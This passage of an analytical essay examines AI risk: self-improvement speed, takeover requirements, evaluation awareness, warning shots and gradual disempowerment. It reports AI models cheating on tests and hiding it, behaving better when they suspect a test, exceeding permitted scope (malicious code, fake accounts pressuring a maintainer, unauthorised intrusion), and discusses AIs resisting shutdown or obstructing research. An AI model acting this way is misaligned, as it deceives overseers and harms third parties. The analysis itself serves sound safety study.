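The formula also assumes that AI twice as able does research twice as fast. The speedup may be smaller, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If each doubling of software ability multiplies research speed by only 2ᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r is greater than 1/a. At r = 1.2, a must be above 0.83. If a is 0.5, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, so progress slows.

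People who expect such a bottleneck argue that some ideas show their value only in very large training runs, which extra researchers can't make much cheaper. Their opponents argue that better software lets the same chips run more experiments, and that more capable researchers choose more informative ones. The two sides disagree mainly about a, and because the threshold is so close to the middle estimate of r, a moderate difference in a decides the outcome.

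In practice, computing power is growing too. The world's total AI chip capacity has at least tripled every year since 2022, according to figures in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Software ability can therefore keep growing quickly even with an r below 1, but its speed then depends on the supply of chips. Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on the supply of computing power once AI can build its own successors.

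### How much AI speeds up research now

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. Anthropic's other 2026 figures give very different impressions of how much this helps.

| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Speeding up a test program | 52 times (skilled people: 4 times) |
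| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Staff estimates of the boost from AI | 4 times |
| Pace of the company's AI research | less than 2 times |

Tokenfeed reports that the third row comes from a survey of 130 employees, and that Anthropic considers the eightfold figure almost certainly too high and the true gain somewhat below fourfold. The last row comes from the company's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that report describes research as significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast.

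The gain shrinks as the measure covers more of the research process. Engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. When one step gets faster, the steps that haven't changed take up a growing share of the time. At Anthropic the slow step is now people checking code, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes. If AI does a share f of the work k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

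1/((1 − f) + f/k).

If automated work runs 100 times as fast (k = 100), automating half of the work makes research only twice as fast. Automating 90% makes it nine times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 50 times as fast. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last tenth of the work, so a modest speedup today is weak evidence about how fast research will go after people stop checking the code.

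Google's figures support the same conclusion as Anthropic's. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses a new Google model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI automates some parts of it.

The Decoder summarises three futures that Anthropic has sketched. Progress could stall because of limits on chips or energy, AI could do most of the work while people direct it, or AI could improve itself without them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. But saturating growth doesn't flatten early on either, so this is little evidence of what comes next. Anthropic also reports that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. This is little evidence too, because a steady doubling time could mean that r is about 1, or that r is lower and spending on chips is making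 up the difference.

### Would AI refuse to build its successor?

The loop could also stall if the AI avoids improving itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI able to build a more capable successor would face the same problem that people face when they build AI. It couldn't be sure that the successor would share its aims, and a stronger system with other aims could take its resources or shut it down. The argument requires only that the AI act as if it had aims.

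An AI that trained a successor on its own goal could still produce one with a different goal, because systems often learn something slightly different from what their training rewards. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers placed the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

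Salib expects AI to become able to recognise this danger first, then to improve itself, and only later to give a successor the right aims. The reasoning is that most people can grasp the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of aims. If so, AI would reach roughly human ability and then hold back from improving itself, giving people time to solve the problem first. Salib acknowledges that an AI that had solved the problem would carry on, and that a narrow tool with no model of its own goals would have no reason to stop.

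If Salib is right, self-improvement would begin to slow at about human level because AIs would choose not to build successors. But at present companies decide whether to build a successor, and models carry out research tasks on their instructions. Salib's prediction of a plateau applies only if AIs make that decision themselves. Models already outperform most people at many cognitive tasks, and even GPT-4 could explain Salib's argument, yet progress has not levelled off. This doesn't refute the claim about what AIs would choose, but it shows that their preferences have little effect while companies make the decision.

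An AI might also prefer to help design its successor. Suppose it expects its developer to replace it within a year whatever it does. If a successor that people design alone has a 5% chance of sharing its aims, and one that it helps design has a 30% chance, helping is the better option, even though the successor probably still won't share its aims. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that could expect to avoid replacement by not helping.

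Many copies of the same AI could speed up research without changing its aims. Salib replies that a goal such as "maximise what I produce" turns a copy into a competitor. The agents on OpenAI's message boards are some evidence against this, since they cooperated and most of them ran the same model.

Salib adds that a few AIs could agree to hold back, and might even obstruct human research to keep people from building something more dangerous. This would slow the loop, but an AI that secretly damages its developer's work is already out of control.

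### What a takeover needs besides speed

Fast progress in AI is not itself a catastrophe. If AI doubled in ability every month but still did what people asked and stopped when told to, it could bring rapid advances in medicine, along with a great deal of disruption. A takeover, in which AI gains lasting control against people's wishes, requires two things besides fast progress.

One is aims that conflict with ours. The standard argument, which Salib restates, starts from the claim that a system can be highly capable whatever its goal, so ability doesn't guarantee good aims. Some intermediate goals also help with almost any final goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with more money and computers. An AI told only to remove the dust from one room might therefore use vast resources rechecking its work and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

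This argument shows how a conflict could arise, but not how often training produces one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates undiscovered misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as very unlikely in the models it covers. The limits it lists for its assessment include possible sudden changes in a model's abilities and inclinations as models grow.

The other requirement is the means to prevail. An AI could be a brilliant researcher and still have no access to money, weapons or computers outside one building. It would have to gain that access and keep it after people reacted, and other AI systems might be helping those people. It could survive by copying itself onto other machines, but with the limits described in the section on malware.

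Suppose, for illustration, that runaway progress has a 50% chance of happening, that the resulting AI has a 20% chance of having aims that conflict with human ones, and that an AI with such aims has a 30% chance of taking over. The chance of a takeover by this route is then 3%, and halving any one of the three probabilities halves it. A takeover could also happen without runaway progress if people built a dangerous system directly.

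Speed makes the other two more likely, though. In the table's r = 2 row, every doubling from the seventh on takes less than a month, so a month-long safety review would end after the system it examined was obsolete. Goldstein also reports Anthropic's warning that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of passing on its aims intact, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. At one generation per doubling, the last five would take three months in total.

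An AI takeover would escalate once under way, because each gain in money or access would make the next one easier. It would also weaken the response, because the AI's most useful targets would be the people and systems able to switch it off. The harm would become irreversible once nothing could switch the AI off, which might happen before anyone had died.

### When training removes the warning

Testing an AI for misconduct can make later misconduct harder to detect, unlike testing sewage for a virus. If a test reveals misconduct, developers train the model against it, and the training may remove the misconduct or only its visible signs.

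Google disclosed in October 2026 that it had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It then measured this effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's finding that terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the share of cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

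Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. For every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned, so unmentioned cheats had increased roughly fourfold. A developer who looked only at the wording would have thought the model was improving when it was in fact cheating more.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The 126 is less certain than the other numbers because Google inferred it from features of the solutions. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

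Asking a model afterwards what it did may not help. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### When a model suspects a test

Tests before release are supposed to provide the earliest warning. In one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

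A model that considers whether it is being tested does no harm if it then behaves as it would anyway. The danger, which the safety lab Apollo Research (2026) describes, is a system that is capable of deception, recognises tests and acts differently once in use. Passing a test would then be weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models have a serious hidden fault, and that a test catches 80% of those and never flags a sound model. Among the models that pass, 2.2% are faulty. If most faulty models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them, the figure rises to 8.2%, close to the 10% expected with no test.

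Evidence is limited on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models often cheated and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer whose tests were that obvious would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

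Anthropic has looked for signs of test awareness inside its models as well as in their writing. In 43% of transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.

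Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers not to excuse a model's misbehaviour because it believed its surroundings were simulated. They found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

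Test awareness is one of several problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### One chance, or many small failures first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues that people will have to get safety right the first time they build an AI that could defeat them. An AI whose aims conflict with theirs has good reason to cooperate until it expects to win, because people would retrain it or shut it down after a failed attempt. The first real test of safety methods that worked on weaker systems would therefore come with an AI strong enough to win, and nobody could learn from a failure.

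The opposing view is that ability and judgement develop unevenly. Some systems would try too early, misjudge their chances or be too clumsy to hide what they were doing. They would fail visibly, and developers would learn from it while the stakes were still low. To wait for years, an AI would have to be good at planning and self-control before it was good enough to win, and many systems would not be.

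The chance of a warning depends heavily on how many generations of AI fall into this gap, where they are capable of a serious attempt but not of winning. If five do, and each has a 20% chance of making an attempt that people notice, the chance of at least one warning is 67%. If progress is so fast that only one does, the chance is 20%. The 67% figure assumes that the generations are independent. If they share a tendency to wait, as a common fault would make likely, five generations may provide little more warning than one.

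Weaker systems failed visibly in 2026. During AISI's tests of hacking ability that July, Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm, although the actions reached people outside the test. In another evaluation, a model's attempt to get into the testing system set off a security alert, and AISI again found no damage. Both incidents are the kind of warning shot that the second view predicts.

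But these models were recklessly pursuing their immediate tasks. Nothing suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power, or that they misjudged when to strike. The incidents show that AI can fail visibly through haste. A system waiting for a better opportunity would not have caused one, so the number of such incidents is little evidence of whether such a system exists.

Other evidence from 2026 favours the one-chance argument, or at least weakens the case for relying on visible failures. Test awareness rose, and Google's accident showed that training can hide misconduct without reducing it. People can also miss a failure that left a clear record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January, during a test that was supposed to have no internet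 connection. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three other intrusions. It missed the January case because the search had left out some relevant records, and found it only in August.

A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four intrusions and no others as serious, which suggests that developers can catch this kind of failure if they look widely enough. But the January intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months, and a delay like that matters more if progress accelerates. In the table's r = 2 row, the last seven doublings together take less than seven months and make the software 128 times as able.

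## Can slow damage pass the point of repair without a crisis?

In some threat models, damage from AI builds up over years or decades, with a crisis only at the end or no crisis at all. A takeover by self-improving AI, by contrast, would be an event that people could date, even if they noticed it late.

### Many small harms, then a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society over time, until it collapses under a shock that it would once have survived.

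The accumulative path begins with separate, local harms, such as a wave of fake news or job losses in one industry. They spread because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another. As the harms build up, institutions lose some of their ability to correct problems, and each new disturbance does more damage. Eventually a modest shock pushes the weakened system past a threshold.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this process. Researchers have documented many separate harms, including biased algorithms, AI-generated misinformation and breaches of privacy. Cascades between systems also happen, but the well-studied ones spread through power lines and debts, and nobody has measured how much misinformation weakens a bank or an army. On the weakening of institutions, Kasirzadeh cites research in which people censored themselves because they believed someone might be watching.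 That is a real loss, but it doesn't show how much a society's ability to absorb further harm has declined.

Kasirzadeh's scenario for the final collapse is set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash and riots follow. After years of deepfakes, people don't know whom to believe, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment and says researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedback involved.

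Small harms could matter more together than apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country can absorb any shock smaller than its capacity c, and the yearly chance of a larger one is 1/c². Suppose also that five separate harms each reduce c by 1.

| Capacity left | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

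The first harm adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of collapse and the fifth adds 1.2, although both do the same damage to capacity. If five regulators each assessed one harm as if the country were otherwise healthy, their estimates would add up to 1.2 points. Together, the five harms actually add 3 points, which raises the chance of collapse within 20 years from 18% to 56%. Kasirzadeh similarly criticizes AI policy because separate groups study social harms and extreme risks and may miss how one leads to the other.

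The table leaves out repair. A country that rebuilt its capacity as fast as it lost it would stay at 10. The accumulative argument therefore depends on damage outpacing repair, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate either rate.

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide. But most essential services kept working and economies recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

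### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence without a final shock. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI fills these roles, people may still vote and shop, but institutions will have less reason to respond to them. This could happen even if no AI seeks power, because companies and governments that keep people in charge could lose out to those that don't.

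The table gives one reinforcing loop from their argument for each area, with the corrections that might break it.

| Area | Reinforcing loop | Possible correction | How AI could weaken the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Firms expect AI to take over a job and stop training people for it, which makes AI more necessary | Strikes, consumer boycotts, taxes on AI profits | AI can replace strikers, and people who earn less have less spending to withhold |
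| Government | Taxes on AI replace taxes on wages, so the state needs its citizens less and can give them less say | Elections, courts, protest, officials who refuse orders | Automated policing and surveillance depend on fewer people who could refuse |
| Culture | AI-made content shapes public taste and also trains the next models | Education, criticism, rules on content | Harmful ideas may change faster than people learn to resist them |

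The cultural loop has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile, manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues note that a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in unrelated models. The harm was slight, and developers now usually train or adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, which has effectively corrected the loop.

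Correcting one area can put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, this protects people against lost wages but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer relies on their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the text that AI models process, draws the same comparison and concludes that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to.

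Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, though. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Norway's example counts against the idea that a state will neglect its people whenever it stops needing their taxes, but it supports acting early, while voters still have leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues make a plausible case for the direction of each feedback loop, but they don't measure how strong the loops are, so we can't tell whether human influence would fall towards zero or settle at a lower level. International competition makes it harder to stop the decline at a chosen level, since a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't.

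### Christiano's two endings

*What failure looks like* (2019), an earlier account by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, allows for both a slow decline and a sudden end. The slow version starts from the fact that AI learns best when someone can measure success quickly. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce crime. As such systems take over more decisions, the measurements keep improving while the things they were supposed to represent get worse. Police forces might suppress complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers.

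People would notice some of these failures and fix them by choosing better measures. But eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct without relying on more AI trained in the same way. Many people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks most people might never agree that society had gone off course.

In the sudden version, training also produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well at first because being useful is the best way to gain influence. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts some automated systems, their failures disrupt others, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. People could not recover because they could no longer run essential services without the machines.

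Good maintenance could make a sudden catastrophe harder to foresee. Christiano argues that if engineers fix every small failure promptly, governments may never see a medium-sized failure that would convince them to pay for larger changes.

The slow version has more evidence behind it than the sudden one. In experiments in 2026, agents cheated on faulty coding tests to get a passing score, which fits the slow version's account of how measurements go wrong. The sudden version also requires systems that pursue lasting influence and can wait for it, which those experiments didn't show.

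### Why removing the cause may not undo the damage

Some systems fail at one level of stress and recover only at a much lower one, a pattern scientists call hysteresis. The standard example is a shallow lake, which turns from clear to murky when fertiliser washes phosphorus into the water and algae multiply. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* models a lake that turns murky when the daily load of phosphorus exceeds 3.7 milligrams per square metre, but clears only when the load falls below 1.3. If the load rises and then falls, these thresholds produce the following sequence.

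| Daily phosphorus load (mg per square metre) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | clear | clear | clear | murky | murky | murky | clear |

At a load of 2 or 3, the state of the lake depends on its history. Someone who reduced the load from 4 to 3 would see no recovery, even though the lake had been healthy at 3 before. Between the thresholds, a strong disturbance can also tip a clear lake into the murky state. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* gives the example of cutting too many water plants. This resembles Kasirzadeh's modest shock to a weakened society.

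Dependence on AI could also have two thresholds. Suppose a company's accounting team costs 100 a year. It replaces the team once an AI system costs less, including the cost of the AI's mistakes. Hiring and training a new team would cost 300, or 60 a year spread over five years, so the company goes back to people only if the AI's cost rises above 160 a year. If the accountants who could teach a new team have retired and rebuilding costs 800, that threshold rises to 260.

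A profession can lose its knowledge without anyone losing a job. If it stops training newcomers and careers last 40 years, about a quarter of its original members retire each decade. Most of the knowledge is gone after 30 years, even though no single year looked like a crisis.

Lock-in is the broader term for choices becoming hard to reverse because so much else depends on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives railways as an example. Before the American Civil War, US railways used more than 20 incompatible track widths, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. After that, changing the width of a single line would have cut it off from the rest of the network. A company that wanted to stop using AI could face the same problem if its suppliers, customers and regulators all relied on it.

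### Could we detect the threshold in advance?

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, a pattern called critical slowing down. This may provide early warning even when nobody understands the system in detail. Suppose a fraction *a* of each disturbance remains after a month, and a new random disturbance of the same typical size arrives every month. The variance, which measures how widely the system fluctuates, is then 1/(1 − *a*²) times that of a single month's disturbance.

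| Share remaining after a month (a) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months until half has gone | 1 | 3 | 7 | 69 |
| Variance | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 50 |

Each month's reading also becomes more like the one before. Rising variance and rising similarity are the two usual warning signs.

Early warning signals work well in simulations but poorly in real lakes. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested them on long plankton records from nine lakes. Most of the indicators did no better than chance, even though the team had processed the data in the way most favourable to correct predictions. Combining data from several species helped slightly, while a recent machine-learning model did poorly.

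Few lakes shifted in the way the theory assumes. O'Brien and colleagues looked at plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of these 18 groups went through a transition with signs of hysteresis. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* cites a review of 135 reported sudden shifts in fresh water, very few of which met strict criteria. Real lakes and institutions may therefore be easier to restore than the model suggests.

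A November 2026 study of honey bees had a similar result. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues found the expected trends in hive temperature records, but the trends did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. Seasons and weather can produce the same trends and cause false alarms. A collapse can also be missed if a sudden shock destroys the colony without any slowing down, or if the records are too short or too sparse. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting variables, the signals may appear only very close to the threshold, which can be too late.

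Even a fairly good signal produces mostly false alarms when collapse is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 institutions are close to failing, and a test flags 60% of those and 30% of the healthy ones. It raises 315 alarms, of which only 30 are correct, and misses the other 20 institutions close to failing. A government that acted on every alarm would waste most of its effort and might soon start ignoring the alarms.

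Slowing down might not occur in gradual disempowerment, because the theory doesn't predict it before a smooth decline. Measuring human influence directly may work better. In the beehives, a falling average temperature was a slightly better warning than more sophisticated signals, though still a weak one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that AI generates, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular content people still create, and how complex laws have become. Christiano's slow version suggests that such measures could become less reliable if governments reward companies for keeping people in charge, because some companies will appoint people to approve whatever the AI decides.

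### Jobs and conversations in 2026

South Korea's recent fall in youth employment fits the first part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that AI will displace human workers, though it's uncertain how much of the fall AI caused. Even if AI caused all of it, the figures don't measure political influence, and young Koreans who can't find work can still vote and protest.

The share of national income that goes to workers would be a closer measure of economic influence. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A lasting fall would support their argument, but a steady share is only weak evidence against it, because in their simplified model wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

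In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on dependence. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would still have up to 100,000 cases daily.

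Some people let Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations rated by users, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated the conversations with these problems more positively than average. If developers train models to earn good ratings, this could create a reinforcing loop in which people reward the behaviour that makes them more dependent.

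The study measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't track what people did afterwards. The increase might reflect a change in who chose to rate conversations. The study also analysed each conversation on its own, so we can't tell from it whether anyone became more dependent over time, or whether the same people would otherwise have deferred to a friend or a horoscope. Sharma and colleagues add that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control, since someone who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars may still go exactly where they want.

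*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how dependence on an AI adviser might grow. Each time the adviser offers advice, a person either follows it or does what they would have done anyway, and following it makes them more likely to follow it again. Reliance fades when they stop using the adviser, so the loop has a built-in correction. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, so it probably overstates how dependent careful users would become.

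### Would people let it happen?

People who lose income or status usually notice and often resist. Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that drift towards disaster without serious opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

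Resistance can fail, and the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička also overstates in saying that the two accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and elections and explain why each might weaken. But if resistance is likely, so is open conflict, which would do damage of its own but also make the problem visible while people still had some power to respond.

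Societies have reversed slow harms that powerful industries defended. Kulveit and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes. Yet smoking among American adults has fallen from over 40% in the mid-1960s to less than 15%. That decline took decades and relied on independent scientists, courts and voters, whose influence Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce.

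In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that everyone would lose influence. Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income will go to the people who own the companies and machines. They could use capable AI advisers to protect their interests, and the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could agree on limits. Davidson thinks it more likely that a small group would gain extreme power over everyone else, and roughly guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims, is ten times more likely than all humans losing power to AI that does what its developers want.

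People may lose control of something they still own. British laws still need the king's assent, but the king doesn't decide what is in them. Christiano imagines investors in a similar position, whose advisers manipulate them into believing their money is having an effect. But the royal example also supports Davidson, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution and knew they were losing it.

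Davidson also thinks a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have better AI to help them. That is a good reason to wait if the damage stays easy to reverse. In the accounting example, the cost of going back rose from 60 a year to 160 because of the wait.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has clearly defined permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki propose that it requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. They imagine a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, but a society's score depends on whose influence counts. If a thousand people controlled everything, humanity as a whole might score close to 1 even though almost nobody had a say.

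Delegating a decision to AI is also different from losing control of that decision. Someone who lets an AI manage their savings and can stop using it tomorrow has given up very little. The second half of Sienicki and Sienicki's definition is therefore easier to test than the first. A hospital or tax office could run without its AI systems for one day each year and record what failed, how long the work took and who still knew how to do it. If the results got worse every year, the organisation would know it was becoming less able to go back to working without AI, even if it had never had a crisis.

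## Have warnings led to correction?

If a hospital tries a day without AI and finds that it can't cope, it has been warned, but someone still has to act. A warning leads to correction only if five conditions are met: someone notices the event, someone traces its cause, the people in charge agree that it calls for action, a remedy exists, and someone has the power to apply it.

A warning fails if any of these five steps fails. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all five succeed 33% of the time. Improving the weakest step helps most. For example, if the first four steps each have a 95% chance and the last, the power to act, has a 20% chance, the overall chance is 16%. Making the first four certain would raise it only to 20%, while doubling the chance of the last would double it.

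### What makes people act on an event

In August 2026, a group of AI governance researchers published a checklist for judging whether an event would work as a warning about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The researchers, who already favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development, doubted that a smaller disaster would persuade everyone else in time.

To pass their checklist, an event must be likely to happen and come early enough to leave time for a response. It must also be vivid, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to gradual change and rarely revise their beliefs over something they predicted. People must blame AI for the event and turn against further AI development as a result. The last item is whether a workable policy is ready, which the researchers left out of their assessments because it depends little on the event itself.

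The table summarises their views on cyberattacks and military uses.

| Event | Why it might work as a warning | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack that cuts off an essential service | People would feel it at once, and AI's part would probably be clear | Such attacks are familiar, and the likeliest response is more AI for defence |
| AI in military command systems | Military leaders would see for themselves what AI can do | Secrecy hides it from the public, it has spread gradually since 2017, and armies find it useful |
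| Armed robots confronting civilians | Footage would shock people | Robots have arrived step by step, and people may blame the manufacturers or the police |
| AI-written software that makes drones far deadlier | A sudden jump could alarm security officials | Governments may respond by investing more |

Past cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life makes more of an impression than technical skill does. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House intervened.

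The researchers conclude that governments shouldn't wait for a warning shot. Their assessments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and support a policy the researchers already wanted. Their checklist is also strict, because a warning counts as successful only if it restrains AI development. If an attack on a water company led every utility to improve its defences, the warning would fail this test even though the next attack would do less harm.

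Their point about surprise has some separate support. For a project published in 2024, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and other forecasting researchers questioned sceptics who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. The sceptics said that a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people, or caused more than $10 billion in damage, would raise their estimate only to 0.25%. By Bayes' rule, they must think such a series is only about 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Opinions may have changed since then, but people who already expect a new technology to cause disasters can see one happen without changing their minds about the worst case.

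### Three earlier warnings

| Case | Warning | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1974: chemists warn that gases called CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone | September 1987: countries sign the Montreal Protocol to limit them | 13 years |
| Air safety | December 1974: an airliner hits a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board | April 1976: NASA opens a confidential system for pilots to report mistakes | 16 months |
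| Laboratory safety | 2020: a pandemic spreads that may have begun with a laboratory accident | No worldwide limits on the riskiest virus research by August 2025 | More than 5 years |

The ozone treaty is probably the best-known success. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. A NASA satellite had recorded very low ozone levels there, but its software flagged them as possible errors, and British scientists with instruments on the ground were the first to publish the finding, in 1985. Governments agreed on a treaty just two years later. It helped that relatively few companies made CFCs, that they were close to having substitutes, and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The damage also built up slowly enough for the world to survive the 13 years between the first scientific warning and the treaty.

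The Virginia crash happened because a warning didn't reach the TWA crew. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain, and United had warned its own pilots. The new system let pilots at any airline report their mistakes with some protection from punishment, so that others could learn from a near miss. It is one of many reasons flying became so safe. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts fatal accidents at fewer than one per 20 million flight hours.

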